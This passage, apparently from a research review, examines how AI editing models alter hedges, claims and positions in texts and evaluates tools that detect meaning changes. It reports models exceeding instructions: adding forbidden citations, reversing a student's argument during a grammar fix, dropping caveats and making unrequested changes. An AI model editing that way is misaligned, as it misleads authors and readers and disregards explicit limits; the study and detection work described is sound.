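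The researchers then varied the request and, in every prompt, also forbade the models to add results, numbers or citations. The table shows what GPT-6-astra did.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
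| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

When asked to polish a text, all 12 models added almost no qualifications. Mentioning a conference in a polishing request made little difference. The models began to weaken or retract statements when the user asked them to check the claims, whether or not the prompt mentioned reviewers. Asking them to "make it scientifically accurate", which a user might well think is safe, produced about as many retractions as the request about peer review.

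### Whether the retreat was justified

Retracting a claim could help the authors if they had claimed too much. To check for this, two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from the rewrites that GPT-6-astra made to address a reviewer's concerns. The automatic labels marked 46 of these claims as retracted.

Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They judged every change warranted where both considered the claim overstated or contradicted by the paper, and unnecessary where both considered it well supported. Of the 18 changes that both called retractions, eight concerned overstated or contradicted claims and eight concerned explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted. They judged 13 of the 18 warranted and only one unnecessary. Most of the retractions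 they agreed on therefore corrected an overstated claim or explanation.

The results were worse for the added qualifications. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A qualification is redundant if a careful reader learns nothing new from it, often because the original had already limited the claim.

The labelling software counted 46 retractions, but only 18 were recognised by both students, so the 7.9% figure is uncertain. Much of the disagreement is about whether an edit weakened a claim or retracted it. The comparison between requests is more trustworthy than the rate itself, because the same software labelled all of them.

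Authors need to see even a warranted retraction, because they might accept it or might know of evidence in another section that supports the original claim. GPT-6-astra saw one paragraph at a time, so it couldn't check other sections. In one case, a paper's readability scores confirmed that one journal's summaries simplified the research more than others, but in the rewrite, GPT-6-astra said that the degree of simplification had not been established.

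AI reviewers may be poor at catching unsupported qualifications added by AI editors. Two models scored GPT-6-astra's reviewer-minded rewrites 1.22 points higher out of 10 than its polished ones. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications from four models' rewrites, scores fell by 0.82 on average, although other content lost in the deletions may explain part of the drop. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's reviewer-minded versions harder to read and rated the authors' certainty at 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the polished versions. The sample is tiny, but the contrast between the human and model ratings is a reason not to rely on one model alone to approve qualifications added by another.

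### How both findings can be true

The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that the models were asked for different things. Someone who asks for a paraphrase or a news version wants fluent text, and hedges make text less fluent. Someone who asks for text that survives criticism gives the model a reason to add hedges. If so, the same agent could delete "may have" from the drug sentence when asked to tighten it, and add that the trial does not establish any benefit when asked to prepare it for reviewers.

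The account is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it, because they differ in too many other ways.

| | Belem and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Mostly single sentences from science and radiology | Paragraphs from computer science papers |
| Requests | Paraphrase, report as news, simplify | Polish, or revise so that the claims withstand scrutiny |
| Models | Mostly small ones, with some larger ones added | Mostly large ones, including releases from later in 2026 |
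| What counts as a change | Either text is more certain, even slightly | A claim is softened or retracted, or a new doubt appears |
| Claims made stronger | Included in the main rate | Labelled, but left out of the main rates |

The finding that polishing is nearly harmless rests on counts of softened claims, retracted claims and added doubts. A polish that made every claim bolder would score just as well on those counts. So the low rates for polishing don't contradict the finding that paraphrasing tends to raise certainty, and polishing may also raise it.

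Only one model, GPT-5.4, appears in both studies. When asked for text that would hold up under peer review, it softened 20% of the claims. It also lowered certainty in 31% of the news rewrites, where nobody had mentioned reviewers, so the peer-review request can't fully explain the softening. A proper test would give the same paragraphs to the same models with both kinds of request, and count the claims that became stronger or weaker.

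Until someone runs it, a reviewer can at least use the editing request to decide which changes in meaning to look for. After "shorten", "simplify" or "make this readable", lost hedges are the more likely problem. After "check this" or "answer the reviewers", it makes sense to look for new doubts and missing conclusions as well.

### Edited essays that drift from their drafts

An agent can also change which side a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 for or against self-driving cars. For each essay, they had the first draft, an expert's feedback on it and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so that they could compare each model's changes with the student's.

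In their most telling example, Claude Haiku was asked to correct the grammar in a student's writing. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America is not ready. The edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so the conclusion no longer follows. A word diff would mark a few changed words in a sentence that the user, expecting grammar fixes, had good reason to skim.

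To measure all the essays at once, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to fix only grammar or to make only necessary corrections.

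Embedding distance is a coarse measure of meaning, however, because it also responds to style, vocabulary and topic. An essay's embedding can change a lot because the essay became more formal, and it can change very little when an edit deletes "not" or "may". The shared direction could reflect a style that the models have in common. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, but they give examples and no count, so their study doesn't provide a rate of meaning change.

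The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions and by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. Students' own revisions typically changed the count of any part of speech by less than 5%. Cutting pronouns can change what a writer commits to. If an agent changes "I think the risks are too high" to "the risks are too high", it turns an opinion into a flat statement.

Some of the changes in content were responses to the expert's comments in the prompt, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. However, the students had the same comments and changed much less.

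The same researchers also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. Of those 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and the other 27 let it write much of the text. A language model then sorted the essays by the position they took. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among these 27 than among those who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 20% of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, the figure for the 27 would have been about 34%.

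Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so this comparison isn't randomized, even though access to the model was. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness has more reason to hand the essay over, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but many of the 55 hardly used the model. The experiment also concerns writing with a model more than editing a finished draft. Still, the heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else, so a user's satisfaction is a poor check on whether the text still expresses their view.

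### Drift over repeated edits

People seldom edit a document only once. Belem and colleagues had each of their five models paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, almost all the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. Radiology sentences kept becoming more certain with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and across the models this share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that became less certain hardly changed.

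The researchers suggest that the radiology sentences had more hedges left to lose. They contained 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, three times as many as the scientific findings. Comparing each new draft with the base version is therefore especially important for medical reports.

Models retract more claims when they repeatedly critique and revise a text than when they repeatedly paraphrase it. Liao and colleagues had models review a paragraph, revise it to answer the review, and then repeat both steps on the result. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of the paragraph's original claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3%, GPT-5.5 10.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 1.2%. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.5 had retracted almost nothing in ordinary single rewrites.

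Retractions did not keep rising after that, but the models began to drop claims. By the third round, 24% to 30% of the original claims were missing, and the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length, which makes the losses harder to spot. Claude also added citations to work published after the paper, although the prompt forbade new citations. When the models only polished the paragraph three times in a row, they retracted almost no claims and added almost no unsupported doubts.

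### How much survives twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, the largest test of repeated editing. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and program code.

Every task is a round trip. The model first carries out an instruction, such as splitting a ledger into one file per spending category. In a new session, it then gets the opposite instruction, to merge the files back into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect editor would return the original, so nobody needs to write a model answer. The researchers chained ten round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and after each trip a program written for that kind of document scored how much of the original content survived.

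| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

These were the best of the 19 models tested, and they lost about 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 was 50%. A model could score well early and still end with a low score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1, respectively.

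The loss was spread very unevenly across edits. Round trips that lost 10 points or more caused about 80% of the total loss, while in many others the document came back nearly intact. The table's last column counts the runs with at least one of these large losses. For comparison, a 25% loss spread evenly over 20 edits would be about 1.4% per edit. Because the loss was so uneven, a reviewer who spot-checks three edits and finds them clean has learned little about the fourth.

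Weaker models mostly deleted content, which tends to leave a noticeably shorter document, while the strongest models mostly kept the content in place but introduced errors into it. Models also did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Scores after 20 edits were about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again, so this result doesn't contradict the guarantee that replacing a passage leaves the rest of a document untouched. The experiment didn't test a tool that can only swap one exact passage for another. Such a tool would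 have been little use for many of the tasks, which involved reorganising the entire document.

It is unclear how far these results apply to reports and policies. Many of the documents are structured records, such as ledgers, chess games and molecule files, because a program can score those reliably. Models did worse on natural language than on program code, so there is no reason to think that prose is safer. Tightening a paragraph may do less damage, though, because it is less drastic than splitting or merging files, and the models handled local changes better than reorganisation. The scoring checks for lost or altered content, so the benchmark measures major damage much better than shifts in certainty or emphasis. For example, a program that compares the ingredients and steps of a recipe would probably not detect a missing "may".

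Three of the benchmark's creators work at Microsoft, which sells the kind of product at issue. In a follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a diagnostic tool and says that current production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is quite possible, since the experiment deliberately used basic tools, but a production system's scores over the same 20 edits would be better evidence than Microsoft's assurance.

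Newer models probably lose less than 25%. Within OpenAI's range, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 over the 16 months between the two versions, and stronger models have come out since. Results from a different test, *WordEval* (2026), give some idea of how newer models fail. It tests models on specific operations in Word files and checks both the requested change and the content that should stay the same. Anthropic's Opus 5 produced 59 documents that opened properly but failed a check. Most had a wrong property or structure, but four contained a change in the wrong place and one contained a change that nobody had requested. A reviewer who looked only at the requested edit would miss those five. However, the test mainly measures whether models carry out Word operations correctly, so its results can't show whether newer models have become any better at preserving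 hedges.

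## Software that locates differences in meaning word by word

A diff that ignores rewording and marks only the words that alter the meaning would help a reviewer catch such changes. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, made this a measurable task called recognising semantic differences. The software scores each word in two related texts from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to a difference in meaning. A word diff would mark all four words in their example, "Nice sweater!" and "Great news!". In this task, "Nice" and "Great" should score close to 0, since they mean much the same here, while "sweater" and "news" should score close to 1.

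For the drug report, an ideal tool would give high scores to "may have" and "although follow-up lasted only", and low scores to everything in the clinic sentence.

### Why one score for the whole text is not enough

A simpler tool would compare the two versions as wholes. An encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing more text, produces an embedding of each version. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

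cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when they are nearly at right angles.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program of this sort, a "drift guard" that raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewrite falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" in a rule about participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

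A stricter cutoff wouldn't have fixed this. The 56 broken rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so the faithful scores all fell within the range of the broken ones. Even with a cutoff chosen on the test data, the guard did little better than guessing.

This happens for the same reason that the clinic edit looked larger than the drug edit. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful full restatement shared about 6%. Weakened obligations were among the worst cases. In one set of texts, the guard rated a rule changed from "must" to "should" as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite in seven out of eight comparisons.

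Frias's test was small, and one person labelled it. Some better encoders also distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. Embeddings therefore contain information about meaning, but a single cutoff on a single score is a poor way to extract it.

A reviewer can't tell from a single score for a ten-page report, even an accurate one, which page to read. Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, tested software that marks phrases that differ in meaning, using 1,000 pairs of English sentences. On pairs that differed in meaning, the best system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F-score of 64 out of 100, and a crude rule that marks every word missing from the other sentence scored 54. Most of Claude's advantage came from leaving harmless rewording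 unmarked, since on pairs that meant the same it scored about 90 and the rule scored 0.3.

The dataset contains only phrases that have a counterpart in the other sentence, so it doesn't test whether software detects a deleted caveat. Lozano and colleagues advise against using any of their methods in production.

### Three ways to score a word without labelled examples

Vamvas and Sennrich tested three methods that need no examples of labelled differences. All three use XLM-R, an encoder for about 100 languages that can produce a separate embedding for each word. A word's embedding also depends on its neighbours, so "may" in "may have reduced" and "May" in "in May" get different numbers. In the formulas, A is the text to mark, B is the other text, and h(a) is the embedding of word a. (The encoder really works with pieces of words, and the program averages their scores.)

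DiffAlign finds the word in B whose embedding is most similar to that of each word in A, and subtracts the similarity from 1:

diff_align(aᵢ) = 1 − maxⱼ cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ))

A word with a close counterpart anywhere in B scores near 0. The program then swaps the texts and repeats the calculation so that it scores inserted words as well as deleted ones.

DiffDel measures whether the texts become more alike when the program leaves a word out. It averages the word embeddings of each text and takes the cosine of the two averages, sim(A, B). Then it removes one word from A's average and calculates the cosine again:

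diff_del(aᵢ) = (sim(A without aᵢ, B) − sim(A, B) + 1) / 2

A score above 0.5 means that removing the word brought the texts closer. For example, if the similarity rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the score is 0.51. One word contributes little to a long text's average, so the scores cluster around 0.5 and only their order is informative.

DiffMask hides a word and has the encoder guess it, first from the rest of A alone and then with B placed in front. Let H be the encoder's surprise at the hidden word, which is high when the encoder gave that word a low probability. Then:

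gain = (H without B − H with B) / (the larger of the two)

diff_mask(aᵢ) = 1 − max(0, gain)

Suppose the hidden word is "84" in the drug sentence. B also mentions 84 adults, which cuts the surprise from 8 to 1, so the gain is 7/8 and the score is 0.125. If the hidden word is "may" and B lacks it, B doesn't reduce the surprise, so the gain is 0 and the score is 1. A high score can therefore reveal a missing hedge, but words that are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence can also score high, because B has little surprise left to remove.

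Vamvas and Sennrich built their test from pairs of headlines and image captions in which people had rated how similar the matching phrases were. They corrected the ratings for opposites, because the original raters could treat "higher" and "lower" as close in meaning. They then made the test harder in steps by adding paraphrases that kept the meaning, joining sentences into artificial documents, reordering the sentences and translating one side.

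The scores below are rank correlations multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the software ranked the words in the same order as people did, from least to most different, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Each row also includes the difficulties of the rows above it.

| Test | DiffAlign | DiffDel | DiffMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 64.4 | 29.6 | 51.2 |
| Half of the pairs are paraphrases | 62.3 | 9.8 | 46.1 |
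| Five-sentence documents | 57.9 | 29.3 | 49.4 |
| Sentences reordered | 56.9 | 25.8 | 49.7 |
| Other text in another language | 33.5 | 4.0 | 24.9 |

DiffAlign did best throughout. It was also much faster, taking 0.44 seconds per 1,000 tokens, while DiffMask took 97 seconds because the encoder has to process the texts again for every hidden word. Reordering the sentences, which makes a word diff fail, lowered DiffAlign's score by only one point.

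Matching by meaning can also divide an edit more sensibly than the longest common subsequence does. In an example from Lan and colleagues, "went on to conduct" becomes "performed". A method that aligns phrases by meaning pairs "conduct" with "performed" and treats only "went on to" as deleted.

Vamvas and Sennrich offer a public demo of DiffAlign and DiffDel in *Diff tool for natural language text*, but warn that the demo is "not ready for production use".

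### DiffAlign on the drug sentence

The table shows how DiffAlign would compare part of the old drug sentence with "In a six-week trial of 84 adults, the drug reduced relapse." The similarity values are invented but plausible.

| Word in the old sentence | Closest word in the new one | Cosine | DiffAlign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | drug | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| may | reduced | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| have | reduced | 0.78 | 0.22 |
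| reduced | reduced | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| although | the | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| follow-up | trial | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| lasted | six-week | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| only | six-week | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| six | six-week | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| weeks | six-week | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A tool that highlights scores above 0.35 would mark "although follow-up lasted only" but not "six weeks". That is better than the word diff, which also marks "six weeks".

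With these numbers, however, the tool misses the loss of the hedge "may". The embedding of "may" partly reflects the meaning of its neighbour "reduced", so "reduced" in the new sentence is a close enough match that the tool doesn't mark "may" as lost. Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 would catch "may" but would probably also mark many harmless synonyms.

Longer documents make this worse. DiffAlign looks for each word's best match anywhere in the other text, so if the report says elsewhere that the drug "may cause nausea", the deleted "may" has a near-perfect match there and its score drops further. Hedges and negations are common words, so this will happen often. A tool could avoid much of the problem by first pairing sentences and then matching words only within each pair, which Lozano and colleagues suggest as a starting point for longer texts.

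Negation causes a similar problem. When "The trial did not find that the drug was harmful" becomes "The trial found that the drug was not harmful", nearly every word, including "not", matches a word in the other sentence, so DiffAlign has almost nothing to highlight. If an agent inserts a "not", the other words still match well, and the reviewer has to rely on the score of "not" itself.

Encoders also handle negation and hedging poorly. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used MPNet, a strong encoder, to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". The denial therefore scored as closer to the original than the emphatic agreement did. These scores are for whole sentences, so they are only indirect evidence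 about DiffAlign's word scores.

Truong and colleagues then retrained the encoder to push each sentence away from its negated version and pull it towards its hedged version. After this, the denial scored 0.39 and the agreement 0.85. Such an encoder might improve DiffAlign's handling of negation, but it could make lost hedges harder to find, because "I will go to school" ended up closer to "I will probably go to school", and a reviewer needs to see that difference. None of the benchmarks in the study measures hedging directly, so it's unclear how large this effect is.

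DiffAlign can entirely miss changes in word order. Vamvas and Sennrich mention "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", where every word has a match but the journey is reversed. People would also struggle to say which words to highlight. DiffAlign can likewise miss a swap of the two halves of "Although the drug reduced relapse, it caused nausea". The method ignores position, so it tolerates moved sentences but misses changes in meaning that come only from position.

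### From artificial documents to government web pages

*SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) provides a more realistic test than randomly joined headlines, which are not much like a revised report. It contains 224 pages from Swiss federal government websites, each in English, German, French and Italian and averaging about 400 words. The language versions differed because of translation errors and because offices had updated only some of them. Students marked the differing phrases on a scale from 1, for an unimportant detail, to 5, for completely different content. They marked between 10% and 17% of the words.

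Two students worked on each language pair, and both labelled the same 25 pages. The correlation between their labels was 65 for Italian, 56 for German and 44 for French. Sometimes both students saw the same difference, but one marked the whole phrase and the other only a few words of it. Software tested against such labels can't reasonably be expected to score near 100.

The researchers compared three types of system:

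- DiffAlign, with 12 different encoders and no training on labelled differences.
- Language models that receive both texts, an instruction and three worked examples, and write out a score for every word.
- A token regressor, which is an encoder that reads both texts together and has an extra layer that learns from labelled examples to predict each word's score.

They also fine-tuned two of the language models by training them further on labelled examples, all of which came from the artificial documents. The table gives the scores for one or two systems of each type.

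| System | Artificial, English and German | Real, English and German | Real, English and French | Real, English and Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAlign with XLM-R | 44.9 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| DiffAlign with LaBSE | 40.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 43.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Token regressor, trained on English and Italian | 59.2 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 12.4 |

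Every system did much worse on the real pages. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's score fell the most, from about 80 to between 1 and 5, so it had probably learned patterns specific to the artificial documents. The real pages were also longer, covered different subjects and contained fewer differences. DiffAlign's score fell the least, perhaps because it had no training examples to overfit, but it was still far below the agreement between the students.

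Language models tended to mark too little, especially near the end of a document or in the second of the two texts. They also sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. GPT-4o did this on 2.1% of the real texts, too rarely to explain its collapse in performance.

These results probably understate what current software can do with an agent's edits, because GPT-4o is an old model and comparing two English versions is easier than comparing English with German. On artificial English documents with reordered sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 87.9. But the study includes no real English-only documents, and the same model scored near zero on the real pages, so high scores on artificial documents may not carry over to real ones. A buyer should ask a vendor for results on real revisions.

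### Comparing paragraphs of law

*Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on LegDiff, a dataset of 154 pairs of paragraphs from successive versions of Russian legal codes. Annotators matched phrases across each pair and labelled the 458 matches as contradictions (85), where the two versions give incompatible values or conditions; additions (111), where one version contains information that the other lacks; or equivalent (262). A deleted caveat would count as an addition, since the old version contains the extra information. The two annotators agreed on 71.2% of labels, without correction for chance, and a third person settled the rest.

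Most of the unchanged text was identical in both versions and would have been trivial to match, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase it and checked the results by hand. They also tested the systems on the original wording. A system got credit only if its phrases overlapped with the annotators' by at least 80% and it chose the right label. The table gives F-scores out of 100. The string diff is difflib, a standard Python tool.

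| Text | System | Contradictions | Additions | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | String diff | 7.6 | 34.8 | 23.2 |
| Paraphrased | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Paraphrased | GPT-5.2 | 29.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| Original wording | String diff | 40.2 | 60.2 | 100.0 |
| Original wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.8 | 68.2 | 96.3 |
| Original wording | GPT-5.2 | 44.4 | 70.5 | 96.4 |

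The language models did far better than the string diff on the paraphrased text, which resembles what a reviewer sees after an agent rewrites a whole document. They found missing or added content reasonably well but did badly on contradictions, the label that would cover an altered quantity or a changed condition.

The original wording is closer to what an agent produces when it replaces single passages. On contradictions, the string diff almost matched GPT-5.2, and in a smaller English test of 44 paragraph pairs it was slightly ahead (43.6 against 41.2). These scores overstate how well the string diff would do on an agent's edits. It labels every replacement a contradiction, which is a good guess when lawmakers have changed only what they needed to. But an agent also swaps synonyms, and the string diff would mark each of those as a contradiction.

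Some of the models' errors are about where a phrase begins and ends. Lowering the required overlap from 80% to 25% raised GPT-5.2's score for contradictions in the paraphrased text from 29.8 to 51.1. A reviewer would be content with a highlight in roughly the right place, so the higher score is the fairer measure, though it's still low.

### Whether an amendment changes an obligation

Software can find the changed words without showing whether anyone has to act differently. *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026) addresses that question with a dataset of 4,772 entries from successive versions of six EU legal acts on subjects such as vehicle emissions. Each entry covers one provision, such as a numbered paragraph, and is labelled as no change, rewording, updated reference, change of meaning, addition or deletion. Annotators labelled an edit a change of meaning if a manufacturer would have to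 alter its behaviour or reporting, and a rewording if it could carry on exactly as before.

Two amendments show why differences in meaning are hard to locate with software that measures similarity. One replaced "SMEs covered by the Community scheme" with "small and medium-sized enterprises covered by the EU ETS", which changed most of the words in the phrase but not the duty. The other added shipping companies to a list of operators, which barely changed the sentence but extended the rule to a new industry.

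The annotators agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.93. However, 74% of the entries were unchanged, which takes no judgement to label, and the annotators first saw labels suggested by a simple program. The kappa is therefore weak evidence of how often people would agree on the 337 entries labelled as rewordings or changes of meaning.

DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, did very well without special training when it was given the matching old and new provisions. Its F-score was 97 for changes of meaning and 92 for rewordings, and it averaged 91.6 over the task's four labels. Judging from the fractions in the results, the test probably contained only about seven rewordings, so the 92 is uncertain.

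In the harder task, models had to find the matching provision before classifying the change. DeepSeek averaged 56.8 over all six labels, while an encoder had the best average, 60.0. For changes of meaning alone, the best F-score was 50 and DeepSeek's was 39. Wrong matches explain part of the drop in scores, though DeepSeek found the right counterpart for 72% of the provisions whose meaning had changed.

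An editing program can often skip the matching step. When an agent replaces a passage, the program can store the old and new text as a pair and pass both to the classifier. After a full rewrite, it has to search for the matching passages, as in the harder task, which is another reason to prefer agents that replace passages. The classifier labels whole provisions, though, so the reviewer still has to find the words responsible for each label.

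### What these error rates mean for a reviewer

The best systems reached F-scores of about 50 on contradictions with loose matching and on EU provisions when the pairs weren't given. A tool with that score might have a precision and a detection rate of 50% each. If an agent made 200 edits and 20 of them changed the meaning, the tool would highlight 10 of those 20, along with 10 edits that didn't change the meaning. Someone who read only the highlights would check a tenth of the edits and approve the other 10 meaning changes without seeing them.

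The same F-score can describe a much more useful tool. With a detection rate of 90% and a precision of about 35%, a tool would highlight 52 edits and catch 18 of the 20 changes, leaving the reviewer 34 false alarms to dismiss. Lowering a tool's cutoff moves it in this direction, but finding out how many false alarms that adds requires a test on similar documents.

None of these results justifies skipping the unmarked text. DiffAlign is least equipped to catch lost hedges, moved negations and changes of order. It's safer to use the highlights to decide what to read first and then check the rest with the word diff, which always shows a deleted "may". These results don't show whether highlights help people notice more changes.

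A simple program can cover some of the gaps by marking every inserted or deleted hedge, negation, number, unit, "shall" and "should". Yu and colleagues used rules of this kind for numbers, dates and units when they prepared their suggested labels. Such rules raise false alarms, but they don't depend on how well an encoder handles negation. They also miss doubt expressed without any of the listed words. Truong and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that further research is necessary to understand whether a relationship is causal. A list of hedges wouldn't flag the change if that sentence were deleted, so the reviewer still has to read every deleted sentence.

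## Software that compares documents claim by claim

Even an accurate highlight on "may have" leaves the reviewer to work out what the deletion did to the claim. Software can do more of that work if it compares claims, meaning single statements that could be true or false by themselves, instead of words. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split both versions into claims, and reword each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "it caused nausea" becomes "the drug caused nausea".
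2. Align the claims by pairing each old one with the new one that covers the same point.
3. Test each pair for entailment in both directions. If the old claim is true, must the new one be true? If the new claim is true, must the old one be true?
4. Compare how certain the paired claims are and how widely they apply, for instance to the patients in one trial or to patients in general.
5. List the claims that have no counterpart. The agent may have dropped the old ones and invented the new ones.

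A language model can carry out every step. Aligning the claims first greatly reduces the number of tests. If each version contains 200 claims, testing every old claim against every new one in both directions takes 80,000 tests, while testing only the aligned pairs takes about 400.

### Testing entailment in both directions

| Old entails new | New entails old | What probably happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
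| Yes | Yes | Only the wording changed | "Relapse fell" became "relapse declined" |
| Yes | No | The claim lost information | "Relapse fell sharply" became "relapse fell" |
| No | Yes | The claim became stronger | "The drug may work" became "the drug works" |
| No | No | The claim changed, or the software paired unrelated claims | "Withholding the data was wrong" became "withholding the data was controversial" |
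| Contradiction | Contradiction | The edit reversed the claim or altered a number | "Nine patients relapsed" became "exactly six patients relapsed" |

The software has to test for contradiction separately, because contradictory claims fail both entailment tests, as unrelated ones do.

The drug sentence shows why splitting matters. The old version was "In a trial of 84 adults, the drug may have reduced relapse, although follow-up lasted only six weeks." The new one is "In a six-week trial of 84 adults, the drug reduced relapse." Compared whole, they fail in both directions. The old sentence leaves open whether the drug worked, so it doesn't entail the new one. The new sentence lacks the warning about short follow-up, so it doesn't entail the old one. Two sentences on different subjects would get the same result. Comparing the claims separately is more informative:

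| Old claim | New claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trial included 84 adults | The trial included 84 adults | Entailment both ways |
| The drug may have reduced relapse | The drug reduced relapse | Only the new claim entails the old |
| Follow-up lasted six weeks | The trial lasted six weeks | Both ways, if the two periods are the same |
| Six weeks is a short follow-up | None | Missing from the new version |

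The reviewer now sees one stronger claim and one missing caveat. But the result for the stronger claim depends on how the software interprets "may". In logic, "the drug worked" entails "the drug may have worked". In ordinary use, "may" also signals that the author doesn't know, and on that reading the entailment fails. Comparing certainty separately is therefore safer than relying on entailment to catch lost hedges.

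Checking for entailment catches some meaning changes that word matching misses, such as the change from "did not find that the drug was harmful" to "found that the drug was not harmful". The old claim doesn't entail the new one.

Software that compares documents claim by claim can't detect a change of emphasis. If an agent swaps the halves of "Although the drug reduced relapse, it caused nausea", both versions split into the same two claims. Splitting can also remove a caveat before the comparison begins. If the software turns "although follow-up lasted only six weeks" into "follow-up lasted six weeks", the claim will match a new version that gives the length of follow-up but no longer treats it as a limitation. One remedy is to record the connection as a separate claim, such as "the short follow-up limits confidence in the result".

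Errors also add up over the steps. If splitting, aligning, testing entailment and comparing certainty each worked 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would succeed for only 81% of claims.

### Judging which version is more certain

The judge that Belem and colleagues built is a useful example of how to compare certainty. They first tried scoring each text separately. An older classifier scored certainty at 0.997 out of 1 for a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 for a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Both scores were too close to the maximum for the difference to be useful. A small GPT model, also scoring one text at a time, often gave both versions the same score.

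They therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly and judge which presents its main finding more confidently. The prompt labels them Text A and Text B. The model writes out its reasoning and then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. The software converts the answer to a number from −2 to 2, where a positive number means the rewrite is more certain than the original.

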